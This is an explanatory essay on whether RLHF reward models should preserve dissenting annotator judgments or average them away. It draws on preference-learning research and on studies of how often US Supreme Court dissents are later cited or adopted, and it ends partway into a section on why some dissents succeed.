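# Should reward models keep dissenting annotator positions instead of averaging them away?

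## How a reward model turns disagreement into one score

A reward model scores the answers of an AI system, typically a chatbot built on a large language model. Developers train it on human judgments and then use its scores to guide the AI system's training. The judgments come from annotators, who compare or rate answers, usually as paid work, and often disagree. A reward model with a single output has to turn their disagreement into one number per answer. Merging means reducing conflicting judgments in this way, whether by majority vote, averaging or pooled fitting. The alternative is to keep dissent in a form that somebody can use later. Dissent means any judgment that differs from the one most annotators gave in the same case. Choosing between merging and keeping dissent requires knowing what merging does to a disagreement, which is more complicated than letting the majority win.

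### The training pipeline

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, annotators rank possible outputs. Second, where several people ranked the same output, developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority rule. Third, they fit a reward model to the result. Fourth, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the AI system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers can also skip the second step and pool all the raw judgments, in which case fitting the reward model merges them.

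For example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to help train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. For each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was itself a language model, modified to output a single number instead of text. The team then had the AI system answer further prompts, scored each answer with the reward model, and trained the system toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

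Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but most comparisons came from only one contractor because paying for several was expensive. The dataset therefore rarely recorded two people disagreeing over the same pair. Instead, one annotator might favor a blunt answer to one prompt while another favored a gentle answer to a similar prompt, and training had to reconcile these preferences. The loss formula includes the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not which annotator made the choice. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that aligning to the average annotator "may not be desirable", and suggested that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, annotators from that group should be given more weight.

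Collecting human judgments well is expensive, and according to RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many newcomers use AI-generated feedback or an off-the-shelf reward model instead. They inherit whatever merging of annotators' judgments someone else did, probably without a record of it.

### From comparisons to scores

The step from comparisons to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and ties the scores to choices by

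P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

If the two scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half, and it climbs toward 1 as A's lead grows. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

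If 70% of annotators choose answer A and 30% choose answer B, the best fit for that single pair is the score gap at which the formula returns exactly 0.7. That gap is rA − rB = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Two different groups of annotators could have produced that split. In the first, each person leans toward A and would pick it seven times out of ten if asked on different days. In the second, 70 percent are certain that A is better, and 30 percent are just as certain that B is. Both groups yield 70 votes for A in 100, and so a gap of 0.85. That number is a fair summary of the first group, whose members share one view and whose votes for B are noise around it. The second group may well contain two positions, meaning stable patterns of judgment that some annotators share across many cases, but they can't be detected from the number. Asking the same people the same question twice would tell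 the groups apart, since people in the first would often switch and people in the second never would. A dataset with one label per comparison doesn't contain this information, and the standard loss wouldn't use it anyway.

The score also loses how strongly annotators feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), points out that with one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks identical to one split evenly between strong and opposite preferences. Both produce a 50/50 vote and a gap of zero between the two answers' scores.

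*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of how this can do damage. A company builds an assistant for students applying to college and asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users are high-income and lose 1 unit of value from the extra text, while 20% are low-income and gain 20. On average, the information is worth 3.2 units per user. But users choose the alternative in 80% of comparisons, so the fitted score for the information is 1.39 below the alternative's. That gap would be the same even if the low-income students gained 200 units.

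A better algorithm would not fix this using the same data, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that turns such comparisons into one score per answer will fail to track average benefit for some population, even with unlimited comparisons. They also prove that if the scatter in people's valuations has the same distribution for every answer and is independent between answers, then under mild further conditions the fit does rank answers by average benefit. Ordinary carelessness might produce scatter like that, but the Pell Grant case is different because the scatter is large for one answer and small for the other. Muting strong feelings is not always a fault, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", and annotators who could gain influence by exaggerating would have a strong reason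 to do so.

Training can turn a modest gap in annotators' preferences into a much larger gap in the AI system's behavior. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, study direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular variant that uses the same Bradley–Terry formula but trains the system on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The idealized solution multiplies the system's starting probability for each answer by the answer's fitted strength raised to a power, which is ten at the original DPO paper's default setting. The 70/30 split gives strengths in the ratio 7 to 3, which becomes about 4,800 to 1 when raised to the tenth power. A system that started out equally likely to give either answer would then give the minority's answer about once in 4,800 times, although 30% of annotators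 preferred it. Real training runs stop short of the ideal solution and other settings have a weaker effect, but they still shift the system toward the majority's answer, and an answer preferred by 30% of annotators can almost disappear from the system's output.

### Why the result is a Borda count

With only two answers, fitting a reward model gives the higher score to the one with more votes, as majority rule would. With three or more, the model's ranking can differ from the majority's.

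Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator is or which standard they applied. Their central theorem is that when there is hidden context, fitting a single score per answer ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in this setting orders answers by their average win rate against the others.

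The fitted scores rank answers in the same order as their average observed win rates. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score must be zero. For answer A, this means that the win rates the formula predicts against each opponent add up to the same total as A's observed win rates. Predicted win rates rise with an answer's score, so an answer with a higher observed average needs a higher score to match it.

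Suppose 55% of annotators rank answer A over B over C, and the other 45% rank B over C over A. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each answer to each of the others, each answer's average share, and the fitted Bradley–Terry scores with A's score set to zero.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
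| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority of annotators put A first and A beats each of the others head to head. The fitted scores imply that B would beat A in 63% of comparisons, but only 45% of annotators preferred B to A. Each answer gets a single score that has to account for all three comparisons, and B's score rises above A's because every annotator preferred B to C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example in which three of five people rank blue as their first choice of color, but red wins under Borda.

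Whether B is the wrong answer depends on what the developer wants from the vote. Nobody ranks B last, while 45% rank A last, so B is a defensible compromise for a system that has to serve everyone with one answer. Halpern and colleagues observe more generally that Borda rewards broadly acceptable answers and penalizes divisive ones. The classic complaint is that this favors bland answers over distinctive ones. A developer may be content with that, but should know that the training step has this effect.

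C's effect on the result is harder to defend. Nobody ranks C first, and without it A beats B by 55 to 45. Including C makes B win, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Which answers are compared depends largely on what the language model happened to generate, and generated answers tend to come in clusters of near-copies. If a reworded copy of C is added and everyone ranks the two side by side, B's average rises to 0.82 while A's stays at 0.55. Halpern and colleagues treat this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a main weakness of standard reward learning. They describe a weighted version of the loss that reduces it but requires defining when two answers count as close.

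Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model gives yet another outcome. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. The reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is known as Copeland's rule. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A ranks first. The annotators' opinions are the same as before, so the winner changed only because of a preprocessing step that a technical report might cover in half a sentence.

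The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from the set of answers, and a score for each answer that can vary freely. If some pairs come up more often than others, the average win rate becomes a weighted average. The theorem also requires a best fit with finite scores. None exists if, say, one answer beats all the others unanimously, because its score can then grow without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on large scores. The problem seems uncommon. Holliday and colleagues checked 1,399 sets of rankings in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with four candidate answers per prompt and about 17 annotators each, and 1,320 met the condition for a finite fit.

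The theorem assumes that each answer's score can move independently, which is the assumption that real reward models break most plainly. A real model computes every score from shared parameters, which lets it score new answers but also means that changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the simplest such case, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. It constructs examples in which every annotator prefers one answer but the fitted model ranks the other higher, which Borda count never does. These examples were built to show the failure and should not be expected routinely in practice, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted loss that fixes it. Still, the theorem is best read as describing the behavior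 that a flexible reward model approaches when data is plentiful.

DPO departs from Borda in a different way, because its result depends on the language model's starting probabilities. In one CoVal case, Holliday and colleagues found that adding an annotator who ranked an answer first lowered that answer's probability from 0.87 to 0.27. The model had started with nearly all its probability on a single answer. When they assumed equal starting probabilities instead, effects of this kind were negligible.

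### The choice to make

A developer with conflicting judgments can do one of three things with them.

Merging takes the fewest resources, and it is also the most accurate option when disagreement is mostly error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, taking the most common label among three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. That is an improvement if the goal is to match the researchers' judgment. Coyne argues that the choice should depend on the purpose of the annotation. When annotators stand in for the designers, disagreement is noise and a yes-or-no label is often fine, but when they report a community's standards, the goal is to estimate the percentage who would say yes, and rounding it to a single yes or no loses that information.

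The developer can instead keep the spread of annotators' preferences without recording who holds which view. One way is to train a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues propose in the same 2023 paper. Another is to train several reward models side by side. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. The share of reward functions that score one answer above another should match the share of annotators who prefer it, so a 70/30 split among annotators isMatched by a 70/30 split among reward functions. The spread doesn't show who the 30% are or what their reasons were, and no later analysis can recover that information, since infinitely many different populations fit the same percentages.

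Or the developer can keep named positions, each labeled with who holds it or why, along with governing rules, which are written rules for which position or combination of positions decides the reward in a given kind of case. For the college assistant, one position might be that of students who need financial aid, and a rule might let it decide the reward whenever a question touches on the cost of college. This option is the most demanding for everyone involved, and it is worth the effort only if the stored positions get used. Annotators have to give reasons or reveal something about themselves, and somebody has to write the rules and answer for them.

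Courts already keep dissent in roughly this way. A judge who disagrees with the majority can publish their reasons, which have no legal force unless a later court adopts them.

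## Deciding whether a dissent is an error, an ambiguity or a position

An annotator usually dissents with a click and gives no reasons. They may hold a firm view, may have read the question differently from everyone else, or may have picked the wrong answer because they were tired. Storing every dissent would fill the record with mistakes, so a developer has to sort them first. On some questions, the case for discarding them all is very strong.

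### The case for merging

Suppose five annotators check whether an AI system has given the correct dose of a medicine. Each is right 80% of the time, they work independently, and before they check, the dose is as likely to be right as wrong. All five will be right 33% of the time, exactly four will be right 41% of the time, and exactly three will be right 20% of the time, so the majority is right 94% of the time.

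We can estimate how likely a dissenter is to be right by treating each vote as evidence. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it favors by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and opposing votes cancel. In a 4–1 split, the majority is three votes ahead, so the odds in its favor are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, and the lone dissenter is right 1 time in 65, or about 1.5%. In a 3–2 split, the majority is one vote ahead, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the minority is right 20% of the time.

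Out of 1,000 questions like this, about 672 would draw at least one dissent, and the dissenting side would be right on about 58 of them. A developer who kept every dissent would store more than ten wrong ones for each right one. Collecting more votes would work better. Adding two annotators to each 3–2 split would correct about 25 answers on balance, while only about six of the lone dissents would be right and some 410 would be wrong.

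But real annotators violate the assumptions behind these figures. Suppose one question in ten involves a common misconception, and each annotator is right 20% of the time on those questions and 87% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still about 80%, but a lone dissenter is now right 11% of the time. On the questions with the misconception, the majority is right only 6% of the time, and adding more annotators who share the misconception lowers that further.

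Unequal skill has an even larger effect. If one annotator is a pharmacist who is right 99% of the time and the other four are right 75% of the time, the average accuracy is again about 80%. When the pharmacist disagrees with all four, the odds are 99 to 81 that the pharmacist is right, a probability of 55%.

When a question has no single right answer, it makes no sense to ask how likely the dissenter is to be right. If 80% of people want gentle advice about a breakup and 20% want blunt advice, a panel of five will often split 4–1 without anyone being mistaken. But five people are too few to represent both preferences reliably, because about a third of such panels would include nobody from the 20%.

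### What the annotators are there to do

Whether a dissent can be an error depends on what the developer wanted from the annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers don't have time to consider. They can give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, like a small legislature whose decisions bind the designers because its members represent the public. The example questions in the table are Coyne's, and the last two columns add what each role implies for a dissent.

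| Role | Example question | What a dissent is | Default handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | A failed imitation, or a sign of unclear instructions | Overrule it, and fix the instructions if it recurs |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Probably an error | Merge, unless the dissenter knows something the others don't |
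| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | One count toward the minority's share | Keep the percentage |
| Authority | Should the system take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | A lost vote | Keep it on record, with a rule for when it governs |

The jury arithmetic applies only to the second row. In the third row, removing annotators who often disagree with the rest would distort the estimate the developer is paying for, and high agreement between annotators does not indicate quality.

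Kept dissents have their best claim to govern in the authority row. Coyne notes that majority rule is most convincing when people vote on many questions, so that those who lose on one can win on another. The usual defense of outvoting annotators is therefore weakest when the same ones dissent in the same direction case after case, because they lose on every related question.

Annotators often don't know which role they have. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, whose annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but weren't told whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. Some of their disagreement may therefore have come from different understandings of the task. Coyne recommends a separate annotation task for each quality, with its own instructions and a suitable role, so that annotators judge tone and dosage separately,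 for example.

### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the causes of disagreement in the most detail, using the individual judgments behind two datasets previously released only in merged form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The original HelpSteer2 release had dropped its most disputed examples.

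The team built a list of ten causes from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset, and three team members then classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
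| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the system is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disputes are about style. A preference for short answers can be a stable position, but it hardly needs a rule for everyone when the developer could let users choose a length. The disputes over safety and refusals are closer to what people mean when they worry about silenced minorities, and in these samples almost all of them came from MultiPref.

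Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and not annotator error, but their design can't quite support that. They inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking the annotators. Their table of causes has a row for the AI system's mistakes, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, but none for the annotators' own mistakes. An annotator who chose at random between a long answer and a short one would probably be counted as having a view about length.

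They also checked whether ordinary reward models give smaller score gaps to disputed pairs than to agreed ones. The single-score models got between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 means guessing. A developer therefore can't recover the disputed cases later from an ordinary reward model's scores, and has to sort them while the individual judgments still exist.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, investigated a possibility that Zhang and colleagues left open, that many judgments don't reflect a view the annotator holds. They compared ratings that one person gave to the same or nearly the same material on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms,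 where people rate how harmful a request is, ratings of the same request in different words were more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases.

The team then classified 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator's ratings of identical material differed by 15 points or more. They judged that 25 involved no real preference and that 14 were opinions made up on the spot, which shifted with whatever the annotator happened to notice. Four looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a genuine view that hadn't settled yet. The team picked these cases because they were unstable, so the proportions don't apply to annotation in general, but they do show that an unstable rating is poor evidence of a position.

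However, discarding the unstable annotators in PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases, because those annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Some of this link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be an artifact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. They also found that demographics, ideology and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer has to test annotators' judgments for consistency rather than screen for a type of person.

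Sometimes the two answers barely differ, so there is little to disagree about. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label both answers in 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. In 73% of pairs, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels gave no reason to prefer either answer. That figure probably overstates the share of true ties, because yes-or-no labels miss small differences, but the team also read pairs themselves and confirmed that the two answers were often indistinguishable.

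An open reward model trained on this dataset still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of all pairs. In some of these pairs, it had also scored the rejected answer higher before that training. When GPT-4 Turbo rated one answer above the other in those pairs, it matched the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% in pairs where the reward model matched the human choice both before and after training. The simpler explanation is that many of those human choices were close to random, though the two separately trained models might share a bias. The dataset records only one choice per pair, so nobody can check whether a second annotator would have agreed.

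Carelessness explains less disagreement than one might expect. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to track annotators' reading and found no link between reading less of an answer and disagreeing more. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examines the 50 most disputed ratings in a test of whether AI answers suit Arab culture. In almost all of them, the person who gave 1 out of 5 and the person who gave 5 both wrote coherent justifications, but they interpreted "culturally appropriate" in incompatible ways. Because the question was ambiguous, a developer who stored the two scores as rival positions would be preserving a misunderstanding.

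### Three checks before keeping anything

The procedure that follows from this evidence has three checks, and it makes sense to run the cheap one first.

The same annotator should judge the pair again some days later, with the earlier choice hidden and the order of the answers swapped. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had first called it slightly better.

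Annotators would match their own earlier answers 68% of the time if each leaned 80/20 every time they were asked, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A single repeat is therefore a weak test of consistency. Someone answering at random between two options would pass it half the time, and would pass two repeats a quarter of the time. Extra repeats are worthwhile for strong preferences, while slight ones can usually be merged right away.

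Repeat annotation is more informative when annotators give reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs was true, false or undetermined given the first, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they gave. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error only if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

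By that standard, 129 of 878 labels were errors, although the sentence pairs came from a pool already known to be contentious. With the errors removed, pairs still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels. A major strength of this design is that the majority can't declare a dissent mistaken. But reviewers also saw the other explanations, and some may have given in to social pressure.

**Annotators may disagree because they answered different questions.** Having them label the pair again under the same instruction can't settle whether they did. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent next to one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". The developer has to read the annotators' explanations or ask what they meant, then rewrite the instruction and have both sides judge the pair again. If they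 now agree, the split was an ambiguity and there is no dissenting position to keep.

Sometimes the user's request is itself ambiguous. One prompt in Zhang and colleagues' data reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and one answer introduces itself as a database while the other displays a command prompt. Rewriting the annotators' instructions won't resolve that ambiguity, and it may be better to reward an answer that asks what the user meant. Disagreement that looks like ambiguity can also reflect a position. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that people from different groups may systematically read the same text in different ways. If annotators still disagree after their instructions are rewritten, the dissent should go on to the last check.

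**See whether the dissent recurs.** A position is a pattern, so the same people should dissent in the same direction on related cases, and other people should join them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical version of this test for data like VariErr's, where annotators judge one another's labels. They model the log-odds that a judge accepts a label as

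baseline + labeler + judge + item + (labeler–judge pair),

where each term after the baseline stands for how much that source raises or lowers acceptance. If the items account for most of the variation, some cases are hard and everyone is struggling toward the same answer, which favors merging. If the labelers and the labeler–judge pairs account for most of it, some annotators reliably accept each other's reasoning and reject other people's. That is what camps look like in data.

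Chew and colleagues also reanalyzed the VariErr labels for errors. When they defined errors by the consensus, the odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous items, partly because they had identified those items from the annotations themselves. But when they defined errors by what each annotator later said about their own label, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators still stand by many labels that look wrong compared with the majority's.

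This check needs enough annotators who judge many of the same items. A view held by 5% of people will be missing from a panel of 20 more than a third of the time, so one consistent dissenter is a reason to recruit more people before treating the dissent as a position. Running all three checks on a whole dataset would cost too much, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items can be informative. The money is best spent on disputes where a different answer would change what the system does.

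If a dissenter on a factual question gives a reason that somebody can check, the developer should check it, however the other annotators voted.

### Which positions are worth keeping

A position that passes the checks is real but not necessarily useful. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) gives four reasons why disagreement can improve what a group knows. People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge, and they share it more thoroughly when they expect to disagree. Members of marginalized groups often understand the harms they face better than outsiders do. Open disagreement pushes each side to produce evidence and examine the other side's. Disagreement among competent people is itself a reason for everyone to be less confident.

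They argue that disagreement matters on more than subjective questions, contrary to the common view, but that not every minority position is worth preserving. Dissent is most valuable when a task is complex, uncertain or dependent on particular experience, and it adds little on routine tasks.

In Fazelpour and Fleisher's factual example, one evaluator alone sees a privacy risk in an AI system's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. In a panel of five, the jury calculation would give her a 1.5% chance of being right. That figure would be badly wrong, because she has information that the others lack. Fazelpour and Fleisher's account handles this case well, but it doesn't lead to storing her dissent as a position. Once she names the datasets, her colleagues can check her claim, and either they or she will change their minds. Her reason is worth keeping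 only until somebody acts on it. A record of the vote is enough to capture the remaining doubt, since under the earlier assumptions the majority has a 20% chance of being wrong after a 3–2 split and about a 0.1% chance after a unanimous vote.

Their value-laden example is hate speech, where researchers have also compared models that keep annotators' views separate with models that merge them. Suppose a few annotators recognize a phrase as a coded insult and the majority doesn't. Part of this dispute is factual too, since it concerns what the phrase means and whom it hurts, and the minority may know more about both. But people can agree on those facts and still differ on how much offense justifies blocking a sentence. Fazelpour and Fleisher choose to consider only benefits for knowledge, so their account can't settle that disagreement. With Coyne's authority role, we can at least ask whose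 decision it is.

They warn that belonging to a group doesn't guarantee insight into its situation, which comes from thinking that situation through with other members. Hiring more annotators from a demographic category may therefore miss this insight and give the developer false confidence. Most of the benefits they describe also depend on people exchanging reasons, which annotators working alone never do. Storing an annotator's justification captures some of this, compared with almost none from storing a click.

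### Recording a position without letting it govern

Some positions will pass every check and still be harmful. One request in Zhang and colleagues' data is for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Annotators split between an answer stating that there are none and one that begins to list some. Those who preferred the list may be sincere, consistent and numerous. The objection is that a system for preserving dissent would preserve their position too, and perhaps act on it.

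Merging judgments offers less protection than it seems to against annotators who prefer harmful answers. When a developer pools all the judgments, these annotators raise the harmful answer's score in proportion to their numbers, and nobody can see it happening. With a majority vote on each pair, they have no influence while they are a minority but decide the result once they are the majority. A developer who has identified their position can set its weight to zero by adopting a governing rule that excludes it.

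That is possible because recording a position and letting it determine the reward are separate decisions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) also takes courts as a model for this, but goes further, arguing that preserving human variation is an end in itself ("Selbstzweck"). One can accept that argument and still exclude a recorded position from the reward.

Recording dissent carries risks because a list of who holds unpopular views is sensitive, and a later team with different aims could start using a stored position that had been left unused. If no rule will ever allow a position to determine rewards, a count and a short description may be all that is worth storing. Positions that might determine rewards one day need fuller records, and how much to spend on those records depends on how often anyone is likely to consult them.

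## How often court dissents are later used, and why

The US Supreme Court's nine justices decide each case by majority vote, and the Court has published dissents for more than two centuries. Researchers have traced what happened to thousands of them. Their findings give developers some idea of how often people return to a stored dissent, and why.

### Later majorities ignore most dissents

Hinkle and Nelson (2017), in *How to Lose Cases and Influence People*, searched the Supreme Court's majority opinions for citations of 5,795 dissents written between 1937 and 2014. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*, a summary of the study, later majority opinions cited 923 of them, or 16%, neutrally or favorably at least once. The final share will be somewhat higher, because the most recent dissents had little time to be cited.

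In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011) got a similar result from a smaller sample. They took the Court's decisions from 1963, 1980 and 1990 and counted later citations of the majority opinions and the dissents. In 206 cases there was exactly one dissenting opinion, which several justices might have signed. The Court never cited 175 (85%) of these dissents. It cited the majority opinions in the same cases 7.8 times on average and the dissents 0.24 times, a ratio of 32 to 1.

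Lower courts give dissents a little more attention. The federal appeals courts, which sit one level below the Supreme Court and must follow its majority opinions, cited 98 of the 206 dissents at least once. But they cited the majority opinions 94 times as often as the dissents.

Later opinions rarely cite dissents written by appeals judges. Epstein and colleagues looked at 80 of these dissents from 1989 to 1991. Judges in the same circuit (regional appeals court) never cited 72 of them, and judges in other circuits never cited 75. One likely reason is workload. An appeals judge writes about 54 majority opinions a year, compared with eight to ten for a Supreme Court justice, so appeals courts have less time to reconsider what they have already decided.

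### When the Court overturns a decision

Citation counts are a poor measure of a dissent's influence, because a judge may cite a dissent just to note that the earlier vote was close. In *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, Smelcer (2015) therefore looked at cases where the Court overturned the decision that the dissenter had opposed. She reasoned that the Court would be most likely to make serious use of a dissent in those cases.

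She used two reference lists to identify 148 Supreme Court decisions that overturned an earlier decision in which at least one justice had dissented. Pairing each dissent with the majority opinion that later overturned the decision gave 288 overruling pairs. Her measure of the justices' ideology begins in 1946, so she could analyze only the 180 pairs in which both decisions came after 1945.

| What the overturning majority did with the dissent | Pairs | Share of 180 |
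|---|---|---|
| Did not cite it | 106 | 59% |
| Cited it neutrally | 26 | 14% |
| Cited it negatively | 2 | 1% |
| Cited it positively | 46 | 26% |
| Adopted its reasoning (included in the 46) | at least 15 | 8% |

The majority cited the dissent in 74 of the 180 pairs, or 41%. One of Smelcer's tables gives 39.4%, which would be 71 pairs, but the difference is too small to matter here.

In a neutral citation, a judge might take a fact from the dissent. When the Court banned the death penalty for juveniles in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), it cited an earlier dissent by Justice Brennan for the point that young people have little control over their surroundings. In a positive citation, a judge might credit the dissenters with foresight. In *California v. Acevedo* (1991), a case about searching containers in cars, Justice Blackmun wrote that the existing rules had turned out to be as confusing as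 the dissenters had predicted. Neither opinion adopted the dissent it cited, because neither took over its reasoning.

The clearest example of adoption is *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Court had upheld a state law against sodomy. Justice Stevens argued in dissent that a state can't ban a practice just because the majority has traditionally considered it immoral, and that the constitutional protection of liberty covers the intimate choices of unmarried people as well as married ones. In *Lawrence*, Justice Kennedy quoted this passage for the majority and wrote that Stevens's analysis "should have been controlling in *Bowers* and should control here". Smelcer counts nine explicit adoptions like this one among the 15. In the others, the majority relied on the dissenter's argument without saying so.

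So even when the Court came to agree that a decision was wrong, it adopted a given dissent only about one time in twelve. The rate looks higher when we count overturning decisions instead of dissents, because a decision counts if its majority adopted any one of the matching dissents. The 148 decisions in Smelcer's full set had nearly two matching dissents each. If that ratio also holds for the 180 pairs, they come from about 90 decisions, and about one in six of those adopted a dissent.

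### A rough estimate of how many dissents become law

The Supreme Court rarely overturns its own decisions. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* (2026) counts 236 rulings that did so out of 29,202 between the Court's founding and its 2024 term, or less than 1%. In the 20 most recent terms, 21 of 1,471 rulings did so, or 1.4%.

Those figures give the share of rulings that overturn an earlier one, but a dissenter would want to know the chance that the Court will later overturn the decision they opposed. *Standing the Test of Time* (Benjamin and Desmarais, 2012) reports that, of 7,181 cases from the 1953 to 2008 terms, the Court had overturned about 3% by the end of that period.

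The overturn rate must be higher than 3% for decisions with a dissent, because the Court is less likely to overturn unanimous ones. About 60% of its decisions have a dissent. If it never overturned a unanimous decision, the rate for the rest would be 3% / 0.6 = 5%, so the figure should lie between 3% and 5%. Multiplying this range by the rates in Smelcer's data shows roughly what happens to 1,000 dissents.

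| Outcome | Dissents per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| A later majority cites the dissent neutrally or favorably | about 160 |
| The Court overturns the decision that the dissenter opposed | 30 to 50 |
| The overturning majority cites the dissent | 12 to 21 |
| The overturning majority adopts the dissent's reasoning | 2.5 to 4 |

By this estimate, between one dissent in 400 and one in 240 becomes law through adoption. A cruder calculation, dividing 15 adoptions by Hinkle and Nelson's 5,795 dissents, gives a similar rate of 0.26%, or about one in 390. If we generously count all 46 positive citations as adoptions, the first estimate rises to 8–13 per 1,000.

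The studies behind these figures cover different years, and some dissents that will succeed later haven't had time yet. The oldest dissent in Smelcer's data was 59 years old when the Court overturned the decision it opposed. Her count of adoptions is a minimum because a majority can borrow an argument without citing anyone.

A larger problem is that the estimate leaves out dissents that prevail without the Court overturning anything. Later majorities can narrow a decision, one exception at a time, until little of it remains. Other rulings had already undermined the decision that the Court overturned in *Acevedo*. If the dispute is about the meaning of a statute, Congress can rewrite the statute. Judges on other courts can also use a dissent's reasoning. Smelcer describes an immigration case in which an appeals judge in California told his colleagues that a dissent from the appeals court in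 Washington had refuted that court's majority. The share of dissents that eventually influence the law must therefore be higher than the estimate, possibly several times higher, though it would still be a small minority.

### Why some dissents succeed

Smelcer used a statistical model to estimate what made an overturning majority more likely to cite a dissent. She could not do the same for adoption, because 15 cases are too few.

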